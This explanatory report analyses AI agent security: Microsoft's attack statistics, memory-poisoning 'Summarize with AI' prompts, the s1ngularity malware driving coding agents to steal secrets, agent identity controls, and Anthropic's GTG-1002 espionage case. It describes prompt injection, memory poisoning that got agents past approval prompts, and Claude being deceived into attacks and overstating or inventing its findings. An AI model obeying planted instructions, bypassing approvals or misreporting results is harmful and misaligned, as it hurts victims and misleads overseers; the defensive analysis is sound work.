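The survey also found that 47 per cent of organisations are implementing specific controls for generative AI. Microsoft writes "only 47%" in *Cyber Pulse*, but in the survey write-up it presents the same number as a meaningful jump from 39 per cent the year before. Both descriptions are fair, but they give different impressions of how companies are doing.

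Microsoft mainly argues that agents are spreading faster than companies can see and control them. This may well be right, but the two sources can't establish it together because they cover different companies at different times. The 80 per cent figure is for very large American companies in November. The survey that produced the 47 per cent figure was from the previous summer and covered companies with 500 or more staff, and only 300 of its 1,725 respondents were in the United States. To measure the gap, Microsoft would have to check the controls at the same companies whose agents it counted. It could probably do part of this from its own records, since it also sells many of those companies their identity service.

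Microsoft recommends that companies keep a central registry of agents, limit each agent's access to what its purpose requires, and monitor what agents do through live dashboards. It then names Agent 365, its own product for these jobs. The advice doesn't depend much on the statistics, because a company that can't list its agents needs an inventory whether or not the 29 per cent figure is right.

### A rise of 466.7 per cent

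BeyondTrust (2026), which sells software for controlling accounts with high privileges, announced in March that the number of AI agents in companies had risen by 466.7 per cent in a year. Its data came from Identity Security Insights, a product that maps the accounts in a customer's systems. Techitup Middle East quotes BeyondTrust as saying that the increase occurred at "organizations analyzed through the Pathfinder Platform", so the company was counting agents at its own customers. Lagonsin (2026) adds that some organisations had more than 1,000 agents, many of them unknown to the security team.

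A rise of 466.7 per cent multiplies the count by about 5.7. The percentage alone doesn't show whether the count rose from 3 agents to 17 or from 30,000 to 170,000. Some of the growth is surely real. BriefGlance's *Enterprise AI Agent Proliferation Creates Shadow Workforce, Amplifying Identity Security Risks* names Microsoft Copilot, Azure AI Foundry, Salesforce and ServiceNow among the platforms behind it. But a vendor's count also rises when it signs up more customers or its software starts detecting agents it used to miss. The invented numbers below produce exactly BeyondTrust's percentage.

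| Agents | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| At 100 original customers, of types the software always recognised | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| At the same customers, of a type the software has just learned to recognise | 4,000, uncounted | 4,000 |
| At 50 new customers | Outside the data | 7,000 |
| Published count | 3,000 | 17,000 |

The published rise is:

(17,000 − 3,000) / 3,000 ≈ 466.7 per cent

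The original customers went from 7,000 agents to 10,000, a rise of 43 per cent. The vendor's reported growth of 466.7 per cent is accurate, but a security manager who expected her own company's agents to increase at that rate would greatly overestimate their growth.

A vendor can rule out both effects by following only the customers it had in both years and applying the same detection rules to each year. If it has kept the old records, it can run the new detector on them. BeyondTrust's wording about the organisations it analysed could describe either a fixed or a growing group of customers. Its count could also be high because companies are more likely to buy a tool for finding agents when they suspect they have many. And a count based on accounts may include agents that nobody has used for months, which Microsoft's definition of "active" would exclude. BeyondTrust's figure therefore can't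 be compared with Microsoft's to get a trend.

### Four techniques against AI systems in Azure

Microsoft (2026) reported on attacks in its *Digital Defense Report 2026*, dated 1 October 2026 and covering July 2025 to June 2026. The relevant data are telemetry from AI "workloads", the applications using an AI model that customers run on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. According to a digest on Microsoft's community site, four techniques made up roughly 90 per cent of the attack activity observed in this telemetry. Malicious link injection accounted for 52 per cent, jailbreaks for 16, tool and agent abuse for 12, and identity and credential abuse for 10. These figures cover attacks on AI applications in general, including chatbots that only answer questions as well as agents.

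In malicious link injection, an attacker gets a web address into something that the AI system reads or writes. The attacker may simply want a person to trust the link because an assistant displayed it, or may want to steal data. Suppose a planted line instructs the shop's support agent to end its answer with an image and to put the customer's phone number into the image's web address. When the clerk's screen loads the image, it requests that address from the attacker's server without anyone clicking, and the attacker can read the phone number in the server's log. *Ungepatchte Schwachstellen*, an account of the report in the German trade magazine IT-Administrator, describes the category as injected links with an outflow of data, which suggests that this kind of theft is at least part of it.

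In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker. Tool and agent abuse means getting an agent to misuse its legitimate tools, as when the shop's agent mails the customer list to a stranger, or getting one agent to pass a harmful order to another. Identity and credential abuse involves the keys and accounts that AI systems use to reach models and data. A thief with the shop's model key can run his own prompts at the shop's expense, and Microsoft mentions that attackers steal AI serving capacity. A thief with the agent's database password can get into the database directly, without using the agent.

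One attack can involve several of the four categories. The white-on-white line in the customer's email is a prompt injection, which is not one of the four, but it might lead to a malicious link, misuse of the mail tool, or a stolen password. A vendor has to choose one label for such an attack or count it more than once, and the choice affects the percentages.

Neither Microsoft's digest nor IT-Administrator specifies what the breakdown counts. "Observed attack activity" could mean attempts, alerts or successful attacks. IT-Administrator refers to jailbreak attempts, but to links with an outflow of data. If this wording closely follows Microsoft's categories, the breakdown may count failed attacks of one kind alongside successful attacks of another. Microsoft's documentation for Defender for Cloud, its product that raises alerts about Azure workloads, includes an alert whose title refers to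 a jailbreak attempt blocked by a filter. If the breakdown counts alerts like that one, some of the 16 per cent consists of failed attacks.

The choice of unit could change the ranking. A person trying to jailbreak a chatbot may try 200 wordings in an evening, which makes 200 attempts, perhaps 50 alerts, and at most one success. Hired security testers also set off alerts, so unless Microsoft filtered those alerts out, some of the recorded attacks are tests that customers commissioned.

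Some techniques are also easier to detect than others. Software can check a link against a list of known malicious addresses, but misuse of a permitted tool may look like ordinary work. The 12 per cent for tool and agent abuse is therefore probably too low relative to the 52 per cent for links, though an outsider can't tell by how much.

Microsoft's recommended controls address some of these techniques better than others. Besides a separate identity for every agent, IT-Administrator lists least privilege from the first day, short-lived credentials for each tool call, and agents that verify each other's identity before they exchange orders. These controls apply most directly to tool abuse and credential abuse, which together make up 22 per cent of the recorded activity. They would do less against link injection, because the shop's agent needs permission to write the replies that carry the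 link. A rule that stops the clerk's screen from loading images from unknown addresses would help more. The identity controls still matter, because the breakdown doesn't measure damage, and one stolen database password can do more damage than many bad links.

### A falling share with rising attacks

Each Azure percentage is a share, which is the number of attacks that use one technique divided by all recorded attacks. A rate is that same number divided by the opportunities for attack, such as the number of requests the vendor examined. A technique's share can rise while its rate falls, or the reverse, and neither has to follow the number of attacks. The following example uses an invented cloud company in whose second year jailbreaks make up 16 per cent of attacks, as they do in Microsoft's breakdown.

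| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| All recorded attacks | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Jailbreaks | 300 | 480 |
| Jailbreaks as a share of attacks | 30 per cent | 16 per cent |
| Requests examined | 1 million | 4 million |
| Jailbreaks per million requests | 300 | 120 |

Jailbreaks rose by 60 per cent, from 300 to 480, but their share of all attacks nearly halved because other attacks grew faster. Their rate per million requests fell by 60 per cent because customers sent four times as many requests. If the number of requests had stayed at a million, the rate would have risen to 480 and the share would still have fallen to 16 per cent. A customer who wants to know how often to expect a jailbreak needs the rate, preferably for applications like hers, and can't work it out from the share.

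Microsoft's digest gives absolute numbers or changes over time for some other kinds of attack, such as more than 46 million messages or calls impersonating a business contact, and a 26 per cent fall in password attacks. For AI workloads, it gives only the four shares for one year.

The same report contains a real case in which the distinction matters. According to Help Net Security's *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns*, phishing was the way in for 23 per cent of the intrusions that Microsoft's incident responders investigated, up from 7 per cent a year earlier. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes* adds that social engineering "overall" fell from 15 per cent to 7. (This can't include phishing, since 7 is less than 23.) It is tempting to conclude that attackers gave up on social engineering. But if the responders handled more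 than about twice as many incidents as the year before, the number of such cases went up:

15 / 7 ≈ 2.1

Percentages also depend on which of a company's records are used. Phishing accounts for 23 per cent of the ways attackers got in among cases handled by Microsoft's incident responders, but 11 per cent in data from Defender Experts, a Microsoft service that monitors customers' systems. Customers usually call in the incident responders when something has gone badly wrong, so the two teams presumably see different mixtures of attacks. The Azure breakdown comes from a different set of records, and there is no comparable breakdown to check it against.

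### Instructions planted in an assistant's memory

Microsoft's *That helpful “Summarize with AI” button* (2026), published on the same day as *Cyber Pulse*, describes step by step a form of attack that the company's researchers call AI Recommendation Poisoning.

A company puts a "Summarize with AI" button on its website. Clicking it opens an AI assistant with a prompt already filled in from the link's web address. Part of the prompt may ask for the summary the reader wanted. The rest tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source, or to recommend it first. If the assistant keeps memories between conversations and obeys the prompt, it stores the instruction. When the reader asks a month later which accounting software to buy, the assistant answers with the planted instruction among its notes about her. Help Net Security's *That “summarize with AI” button might be manipulating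 you* points out that the stored entries can affect unrelated conversations, including ones about health, finance and security, without the user knowing.

This attack would be hard to find in a model vendor's log. In the parcel example, the planted text arrived in a stranger's email, so an investigator could see where it came from. Here the text arrives as the user's own message and looks like a genuine request to remember a firm she likes. An investigator could tell the difference only if the assistant's software recorded that the prompt came from a link.

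Microsoft identified over 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. Its researchers studied traffic for two months, according to *Recommendation Poisoning Threatens AI Rankings*, a second-hand account by AI CERTs. These numbers describe the senders. They don't show how many people clicked, how many assistants stored the instruction, or how many recommendations changed, and Microsoft itself writes of attempts. The count of 31 companies is a minimum, because Microsoft could count only those whose links appeared in the traffic it examined. More companies have probably started doing this since, as Microsoft also found free tools for making such buttons.

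In *Cyber Pulse*, Microsoft calls the same finding a "fraudulent campaign with multiple actors", which sounds worse than what the researchers reported. They found 31 companies in 14 industries using tools that anyone can download, which looks more like a marketing trend than a campaign. The practice is still deceptive, and a criminal could use the same method to plant something more harmful than a preference for one brand.

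Microsoft's evidence for the more harmful version comes from tests. Its Red Team, a group of employees who attack systems to find weaknesses, has found that email is the main way an attacker can plant text in an agent's memory, according to Microsoft's digest. In these tests, the team also saw agents get past approval prompts because of a policy stored in poisoned memory. Such a policy might be "the user has already approved all transfers". The tests don't show that any customer lost money this way. According to IT-Administrator, Microsoft concludes from the finding that fixed rules in the surrounding software, rather than the model, should decide when to ask a person for approval. This seems right even if the attack is rare, because a model that has taken in the attacker's text can't be trusted to judge whether it needs permission.

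### s1ngularity and the agents on programmers' machines

In August 2025, attackers hid malicious code in packages of Nx, a tool for building software that programmers download from a public library called npm. The malware, known as s1ngularity, checked each programmer's machine for three coding agents: Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and Amazon's Q CLI. If it found one, according to Help Net Security, it started the agent with options that loosened its usual restrictions and had it search for secrets, such as passwords and access keys, and for SSH keys, which give access to remote computers. Programmers used these agents for their daily work, and the agents are good at searching files.

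The malware gave the agent instructions in the user's place, so this was neither a jailbreak nor a prompt injection in the sense used so far. Approval prompts help little here because the malware controls how the agent starts and the programmer may not know the agent is running.

The malware leaked about 2,000 secrets and 20,000 files from 225 victims, or roughly 9 secrets and 89 files each. These counts are better evidence of harm than the 50 prompts or the Azure shares because they measure losses. But they don't separate what the coding agents found from anything the malware may have collected without them. They also lack a denominator, such as the number of machines that installed the packages or the number that had a coding agent.

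Microsoft's digest, Help Net Security and IT-Administrator all give these figures, but none identifies whose data revealed the theft. The case's inclusion in a Microsoft report is therefore no evidence that Microsoft's telemetry caught it. Several parties could each have recorded part of the attack. A security vendor with software on the machine could log that installing a package had started a coding agent with its restrictions loosened. The model vendor would receive requests to hunt for passwords, apparently from a programmer's own account. The theft would be counted in neither of Microsoft's statistics, because the programmers had not built these agents in Copilot Studio or Agent Builder, and the agents ran on the programmers' machines instead of in Azure.

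Microsoft calls the technique "living off the AI". As IT-Administrator explains, the programs that do the searching are signed and approved, so a scanner that looks for known malicious files won't flag them. Behavioural monitoring is more likely to catch the attack, because a programmer has little reason to start a coding agent from inside a package installation, especially with its restrictions loosened. Least privilege would have limited the loss even without an alert, because an agent can't leak a key that its user's account can't read.

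## Microsoft's Entra Agent ID and separate identities for agents

The s1ngularity malware started coding agents under the programmers' own accounts, so an identity provider would have attributed the agents' activity to the programmers. The same problem arises without malware whenever a company lets an agent work through an employee's account. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, part of its Entra identity service, addresses this by giving each agent its own account, called an agent identity, so that administrators can distinguish the agent's permissions and actions from a person's.

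### One log line, written twice

Suppose the shop's support agent looks up a customer record. If it works through the clerk's account, the customer database might log this:

`09:14:07 | user: clerk-07 | read customer 4471 | allowed`

If the agent has its own identity and the log also names the person it acts for, the line becomes:

`09:14:07 | agent: support-agent | acting for: clerk-07 | read customer 4471 | allowed`

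| Investigator's question | Agent uses the clerk's account | Agent has its own identity |
|---|---|---|
| Did the clerk or the agent read the record? | Unknown | The agent |
| For whom was the agent working? | Unknown | The clerk |
| What else did the agent read that day? | Its entries are mixed with the clerk's | A search for its name lists them |
| Can the shop lock out the agent alone? | No, the clerk loses access too | Yes |
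| Did the task require this record? | Unknown | Unknown |
| Did the email contain a planted instruction? | Unknown | Unknown |

The investigator may be able to fill some of the gaps in the middle column from other evidence. For example, the clerk probably didn't make three hundred look-ups in a minute. But if an agent works at a human pace, the investigator can't use speed to tell its look-ups from the clerk's.

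Microsoft's real logs are less tidy than the invented line. Software reads mail, files and other data in Microsoft's cloud through an interface called Microsoft Graph. According to Microsoft, as of June 2026 the Graph activity logs did not distinguish agents from other identities. An agent with its own identity appeared as an application, and an agent with a user account (which some agents also have) appeared as a user. Microsoft's *Manage agent identities in your organization* explains that to pick out the agents, the investigator has to match these entries with the sign-in logs, which she can filter by type of agent. If the shop deletes its sign-in logs sooner than its activity logs, she may be unable to tell whether an old entry came from an agent or from ordinary software.

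### How an agent gets and loses its identity

Microsoft previewed Agent ID in 2025 and fully released it in April 2026, according to its release note *General Availability* (2026). A developer first makes a blueprint, which is a template for one kind of agent, and then creates individual agent identities from it. The shop might have one blueprint for support agents and ten identities, one for each country where it sells.

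Often nobody has to register an agent by hand. Microsoft says Foundry creates a default blueprint with the first agent in a project, and KBY Technologies' *Copilot Studio Entra Agent ID* reports that Copilot Studio gives every new agent an identity with no way to opt out. Microsoft (2026) announced at its Ignite conference on 17 November that agents on connected platforms from other companies, including Salesforce, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, would also receive identities automatically. It expected to finish this rollout in December.

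These agents also appear in Agent 365, Microsoft's central registry of a company's agents, their owners and their tools. Customers have registered more than 50 million agents there since May, though not all of them are necessarily in use. Security teams can use the registry to see which agents exist, and can use an agent's identity to set rules that Entra will enforce. An agent may have neither a registry entry nor an identity if an employee runs it on an unconnected service using a password she pasted in.

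Agent ID separates technical administration from responsibility for the agent's purpose. An owner manages the agent's setup and credentials. A sponsor, who needs no technical access, decides whether the agent should continue to exist and what it may access. Mondaq's *Every AI Agent In Your Enterprise Needs A Human* quotes a rule from the *Digital Defense Report 2026*: "No environment should ever have an agent without a human to answer for it."

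The product's documentation has been less categorical. In June, Microsoft wrote that agent identities "can have" a sponsor. In September, it wrote in the documentation for the Chinese version of its cloud that at least one is required. Microsoft may have tightened the rule over the summer, or the two editions may differ.

When a sponsor leaves the company, an automated workflow can notify managers and co-sponsors and transfer the role. This keeps the sponsor field filled in, but the new sponsor may never have heard of the agent. Mondaq asks what an organisation must give sponsors for the role to be more than a name in an inventory. At a minimum, a sponsor probably needs to know what the agent can access and what it has used, and be able to have it switched off.

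An agent with delegated access acts for a signed-in user and can do only what both its own permissions and the user's allow. If a clerk can't see payment details, neither can an agent acting for her. An agent that acts on its own authority, such as one that sorts mail overnight, is limited only by its own permissions. For both kinds, administrators can use what Microsoft calls access packages, which are bundles of permissions that someone approves and that expire on a set date.

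Entra then applies sign-in rules, which Microsoft calls Conditional Access. Microsoft supplies rule templates for agents acting on behalf of users, for autonomous agents, and for blocking any agent that its risk detection classifies as high-risk.

An agent identity has no password or key of its own. When the shop's agent needs the mailbox, the software running it presents the blueprint's credentials to Entra and receives a token, a signed pass that names the agent and the resource and soon expires. A thief who copies the token can use it only until it expires. Semperis, which sells security software for identity systems, says a blueprint can use certificates, client secrets (in effect, passwords for software) or federated credentials. A federated credential relies on the platform where the software runs to confirm the software's identity, so the shop has no key to store. If the shop uses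 a client secret instead, it must protect a long-lived key, and anyone who steals that key can request tokens for every agent made from the blueprint.

Disabling the blueprint disables all the agents created from it, which is useful if all ten support agents share a flaw. If only the French one is misbehaving, the shop would do better to disable only that agent's identity.

The tools for reviewing and removing identities are less mature than the tools for issuing them. Microsoft already documents recoverable deletion and automatic clean-up, but automated management of agent identities from set-up to removal and a combined view of each agent's risk were both still in public preview in November, according to Gerke's *Microsoft verschärft die Identitätskontrolle*. In December, Microsoft (2026) added a preview that lets administrators grant roles within an application for a limited time instead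 of permanently. This matters because the *Digital Defense Report*, as Mondaq summarises it, lists access that is "rarely revoked" among the main risks of agents. A company that issues identities automatically but removes them by hand will probably accumulate unused ones.

### Authority for one task

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), an August guide for security managers, argues that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions the organisation has authorised. In its example, an agent that processes invoices notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it to keep the invoices moving. The supplier is approved and the amount is within the limit, so the payment passes every check. But the renewal is a new contract, and nobody asked the agent to sign one. An employee would have recognised this and asked her manager, and conventional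 software would have stopped because no rule covered the case.

OpenAI's solution is to give both the agent and the task an identity. When the clerk asks for a reply to the parcel email, the system creates a task token tied to the clerk, the agent's software and the permitted purpose. The agent exchanges this token for narrower, short-lived credentials, each for a specific resource and action. The customer database itself checks the credential, so the limit applies even if the agent misunderstands the task. Anything outside the task, such as a refund, needs a new grant or somebody's approval.

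The *Digital Defense Report* similarly recommends short-lived credentials for each tool call. The permission then ends when the call does, whereas an agent with a session-wide token that needed the mailbox at 09:14 can still search it at 09:50. But every step then depends on the service that issues credentials, and an outage there would stop all the agents at once.

The report also recommends that agents authenticate each other. Suppose the support agent asks a separate refunds agent to pay a customer. Without authentication, an impostor could pose as the support agent to request payments, or as the refunds agent to obtain bank details. Mutual authentication prevents both, but it doesn't help if the genuine support agent requests a refund because it followed instructions in a stranger's email.

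Some agents, such as OpenClaw, run on a user's own computer, where Entra controls much less. In February, Microsoft (2026) advised organisations that want to evaluate OpenClaw to use a dedicated virtual machine or a separate physical computer, with its own low-privilege credentials and no sensitive data. It also advised them to monitor it continuously and have a plan for rebuilding the machine. Microsoft gave this advice because OpenClaw combines untrusted code, from downloadable skills and extensions, with untrusted instructions from outside text. On an ordinary work laptop, OpenClaw would process both with access to the employee's files and keys. The advice is sound for a trial, but an agent that never touches sensitive data can't do much of the work companies want agents to do.

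According to OpenAI's guide, stopping an agent and revoking its access are separate operations, because a token issued to another service may remain valid after the task ends, and revoking a credential does not stop work already under way. The guide also says organisations should, at a minimum, log details including the person who started the work, the agent, the task, any approvals and the resulting effect. The OpenTelemetry conventions have no agent field for the person or the approval, so a company that follows the guide must add both itself.

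Formal standards in this area are still at an early stage. OpenAI's guide cites NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture*, which covers computer systems in general and sets out the principle that a system should not trust a request merely because it comes from inside the company's network. For agents specifically, the guide cites NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative and CAISI's summary of responses to a request for information on agent security. The summary can show what respondents want, but it doesn't test whether their proposals work. The guide also cites a proposal by Kasselman and colleagues on how agents should authenticate, which it describes as an individual draft and not a standard of the IETF, the body that sets internet standards. For now, a company that adopts Agent ID is largely adopting Microsoft's design, although the product builds on standard protocols.

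### A misled agent with valid credentials

Agent identities make it harder to impersonate an agent, and they let a company refuse requests outside the agent's permissions. They do not stop an attacker from misleading the agent, because an agent that obeys instructions hidden in an email as white text on a white background still signs in with a genuine token.

An invented example shows how much it can help to narrow an agent's permissions. A shop has 40,000 customers, 120 of whom have an open enquiry. An attacker emails the shop with a hidden instruction for its agent to send him every customer record it can find. The agent obeys in all three cases.

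| What the agent may do | Records it can read | Other customers' records the attacker gets |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the clerk's account may do | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Read records with an open enquiry and reply to anyone who has written in | 120 | 120 |
| For this task, read the sender's own record and reply only to the sender | 1 at most | 0 |

Restricting the agent to open enquiries reduces the loss from 40,000 records to 120:

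120 / 40,000 = 0.3 per cent

The attack still succeeds against 120 people. The restriction on replies doesn't protect them, because the attacker became a permitted recipient by writing to the shop. If the agent has permissions only for the single task, it still follows the instruction, but the database denies its requests for everyone else's records. These denials are also useful evidence, since a support agent has little reason to request thousands of unrelated records while answering one email.

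The reduction comes from the permissions, not the identity. If the shop created an agent identity and gave it the clerk's permissions, the attacker would still get all 40,000 records, although the investigation afterwards would be easier. The separate identity matters because the shop can't limit the clerk's own account to a single record without making her job impossible.

Narrow permissions also hinder legitimate work. An agent limited to the sender's own record can't help a customer who writes from a new address or asks about a parcel she sent to her sister. OpenAI warns that controls that make legitimate work difficult can push users towards less governed alternatives. The shop might reasonably choose the middle row and accept some risk.

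Short-lived credentials offer little protection in this example, because the agent itself requests the data while its token is valid. They help more against a stolen token, but only if it expires before the thief extracts the data. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Microsoft reports that AI has helped attackers extract data in minutes instead of days. A token that lasts an hour would give them plenty of time.

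An agent can also be malicious from the start and still have a valid identity. TechRadar's *New 'BluePhishing' scam sees criminals spoof AI agents* describes research by the security vendor Proofpoint. An attacker creates an agent blueprint in their own Microsoft environment and sends an employee at another company a link to approve it. The link leads to a genuine Microsoft page, so checking for a fake login page doesn't help. If the employee approves, the blueprint is added to the company's environment, where it can support up to 250 agent identities, and the attacker can obtain tokens for them. The attacker needs to fool an administrator to get permissions that cover the whole organisation. The article describes what an attacker could do and, despite its headline, doesn't report an actual theft. It recommends restricting who can approve outside agents and monitoring the creation of new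 ones.

### Evidence for the advice

The best argument for least privilege is that an agent can't leak data it can't read, which doesn't depend on statistics. How many incidents least privilege prevents in practice depends on how often attackers try, how narrowly companies actually set permissions, and how often employees work around them.

OpenAI's guide relies on examples and established security practice, and contains no measurements on these points. Microsoft draws partly on its Red Team, which blames its successful break-ins on "too much standing access, too loosely enforced", according to Infosecurity Magazine. These break-ins show what attackers can exploit, but they aren't a sample of real attacks because a red team chooses its own targets.

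Help Net Security reports that, according to Microsoft's incident responders, attackers collected more credentials once inside in 52.2 per cent of the intrusions that began with valid accounts. This supports limiting each account's access and keeping few long-lived keys. However, the figure covers accounts in general, and Microsoft applies the lesson to agents by analogy.

The analogy works well for stolen credentials. A thief can use an agent's key like the key of any service account (an account that belongs to a program), and the same precautions should limit the damage. The analogy is weaker for prompt injection. A persuasive email can't change how a conventional program uses its service account's permissions. It can change how an employee uses hers, but she may become suspicious, and she can't read 40,000 records in a few minutes. Identity and credential abuse made up only 10 per cent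 of the attack activity in Microsoft's Azure breakdown (90 days of telemetry, according to Mondaq), so the analogy may work best for the smaller part of the problem.

Microsoft also sells the controls it recommends. It says Conditional Access requires a paid Entra ID P1 licence. *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed* (Abdo, 2026) argues for containing agents and promotes two Microsoft products, Microsoft 365 E7 and Project Perception. Abdo runs Microsoft's identity and network access business. OpenAI has a different interest because it sells models and agents. Its guide states that whoever deployed an agent remains responsible for the outcome. This position is reasonable, but it also benefits OpenAI, because its customers deploy the agents. A small shop can follow much of the advice without buying anything new by creating a dedicated account for its agent and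 removing permissions the agent doesn't need.

Microsoft is well placed to test whether separate identities reduce harm, because many older agents still have to migrate to Agent ID. It could measure incidents per thousand active agents before and after migration, and compare the change with that for agents at the same companies that have not yet moved, over the same months. It would need to account for careful companies migrating first. It would also have to judge incidents by the harm done rather than the number reported, because separate identities make misbehavior easier to notice.

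## Anthropic's reports on criminal and state misuse of Claude

Separate identities and narrow permissions protect a company whose agent is tricked into following an attacker's instructions, but they don't help when the customer is the attacker. Anthropic publishes reports on such customers, who open accounts or steal access to them and then use Claude to break into other organisations, spread propaganda or build surveillance systems. The agents in these cases were in real use rather than under test, and mostly did what their users asked.

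### How a model vendor finds malicious customers

According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, which describes its misuse investigations team, a case can begin with a lead from an automated detection tool, enforcement staff, an outside partner or public information. Investigators then review the customer's activity and, if the evidence allows, identify the customer. They ban the accounts, use the case to improve the automated tools, and share relevant findings with governments and other companies.

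The automated tools include classifiers, which work best on openly harmful requests. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an Iranian attacker who used Claude to build spying tools and fake login pages. Claude refused nine out of ten of the openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less consistent when the attacker broke the work into small tasks. A request for a login page looks like ordinary web development unless the vendor knows whose page it imitates, so the vendor has to look at many requests together to recognise the attack.

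Often it has to look at many accounts together too. Anthropic says that Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, secretly forwarded its own customers' requests to Claude and displayed the answers as those of its model, Kimi. In one ten-day period, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts:

300,000 / 5,380 ≈ 56 requests per account

That is fewer than six a day for the average account, which wouldn't stand out among people who use Claude at work. Anthropic looks for accounts with related technical records or unusual activity and tries to attribute the whole network to one organisation, so that it can act against all of it. Even then, the traffic may move to another pool of accounts, as it quickly did when Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts that it attributes to Alibaba.

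Anthropic found some cases through outside tips, so its case list partly reflects who chose to contact it. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, tipped Anthropic off about a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. A tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to a network posting fake grassroots comments in Kenya. Anthropic might eventually have found both without the tips.

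Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, after finding them through automated safeguards and investigations. This is the closest figure to a full count of malicious customers. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that 67.3 per cent of them, or about 560 accounts, used AI for offensive tooling, such as writing malware. That percentage covers only the accounts Anthropic caught. If its classifiers detect malware more easily than, say, a slow search for exposed passwords, the share among all malicious accounts would be lower.

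The number of accounts also differs from the number of attackers. For example, one man in Bangladesh used 29 accounts to produce fake news. Anthropic updated its detection after studying the 832 accounts, so next year's count won't be directly comparable.

### GTG-1002

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and made public in November. Anthropic attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. (GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, Anthropic's label for people it has seen abusing AI.) The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. Over ten days, Anthropic mapped the operation and banned accounts as it found them. It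 also notified victims where it thought this appropriate and worked with authorities.

The attackers had built a framework around Claude Code. An operator entered a target, and the framework divided the attack into small tasks for several instances of Claude, which mostly used open-source tools for security testing. Claude searched the target's systems for weaknesses, wrote and tested code to exploit them, and reported what it found. A person then decided whether to go ahead. Once inside, Claude collected credentials, tried them on other systems, and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. A person approved which data to take.

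The operators got Claude to take part by claiming to work for legitimate security firms that were testing defences. Each task looked legitimate by itself. Anthropic says the sustained nature of the attack eventually triggered detection.

Anthropic's best-known claim is that the AI carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work independently. Anthropic bases this on the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and the patterns of activity. Its logs would contain the time and text of each request. At its peak, the operation sent several requests per second for sustained periods, which is faster than a person can type. Claude also received far more data than it produced as text, which suggests that it was sorting stolen files instead of explaining things to a reader.

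These clues are good evidence of automation, but they aren't enough on their own to establish a figure of 80 or 90 per cent. Anthropic doesn't give the number of operations behind the estimate or explain how it separated Claude's work from that of the surrounding framework. Anthropic says the framework kept track of each attack and moved it from one phase to the next. Conventional software can do that, and can also send several requests per second.

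The share also depends on the unit of measurement. Anthropic gives two examples of how long Claude and the operator each spent on part of an attack.

| Work | Claude | Human operator |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a weakness and using it to get in | 1 to 4 hours | 2 to 10 minutes |
| Extracting and sorting a database | 2 to 6 hours | 5 to 20 minutes |

If the operator spent ten minutes on a break-in that took Claude four hours, the human share of the time was:

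10 / (240 + 10) = 4 per cent

Anthropic puts the human share of total effort at 10 to 20 per cent. This figure may include the work of setting up each campaign, or it may measure something other than time. Work done outside Claude, such as planning or writing the framework, might not appear in Anthropic's logs. A count of operations also doesn't reflect how much each one mattered, because choosing which ministry to attack and checking whether a stolen password works each count as one step.

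The logs also contained false successes. Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally invented data. It claimed to have credentials that didn't work, and it presented public information as a critical discovery. The attackers and Anthropic's investigators therefore both had to check its results, since a break-in logged as successful might not have been. Anthropic says it validated a handful of intrusions but doesn't explain how.

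SC Media took a "handful" to mean a success rate of roughly 10 to 17 per cent, or three to five of the 30 targets. It points out that such a rate could mean either that the victims' defences worked well or that the AI had serious limits. There is no comparable figure for human teams attacking similar targets, so it's hard to say whether the rate is low.

### The critics and the missing indicators

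The report annoyed many security researchers, mainly because it contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that others can use to look for the same attack. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher quoted by CyberScoop, objected that the techniques were all off the shelf and that detections for them already existed. A consultant quoted by The Stack called the report "90% Flex 10% Value". BleepingComputer, in an article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, reported that Anthropic had not answered its requests for technical details.

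Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. It didn't want to share them with the public. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, shared some of the concerns about transparency but credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks.

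Beaumont's criticism is compatible with Anthropic's main claim. Anthropic wrote that the attackers relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools. A company that can already detect those tools should be able to detect them whether a person or an agent runs them, although it may have less time to react to an agent. The missing indicators were a bigger problem for verification. Companies that weren't Anthropic's partners couldn't search their own logs for the campaign, and independent researchers couldn't test the attribution to China. SC Media noted that Anthropic had not explained how it made the attribution and that no government agency had publicly confirmed it at the time.

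Anthropic has since changed its practice, and its September 2026 report gives network addresses, domain names, messaging identifiers or malware names for many of its cases. These details go out of date quickly, and some of the activity was about nine months old when the report came out. Outsiders can still use them to confirm that the attackers' servers existed and to look for those servers in old logs, but they can't confirm how much of the work Claude did, because the evidence for that remains in Anthropic's records.

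### The September 2026 report

The report is 154 pages long, according to Hindustan Times' *Bioweapons research, election meddling and a Yemen-based missile cell* (2026). Anthropic released it on 10 September, and it includes activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It covers seven areas of harm: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation (training a model on another model's answers). Only one case of misuse, a distillation case, involved Fable or Mythos, Anthropic's most capable model classes.

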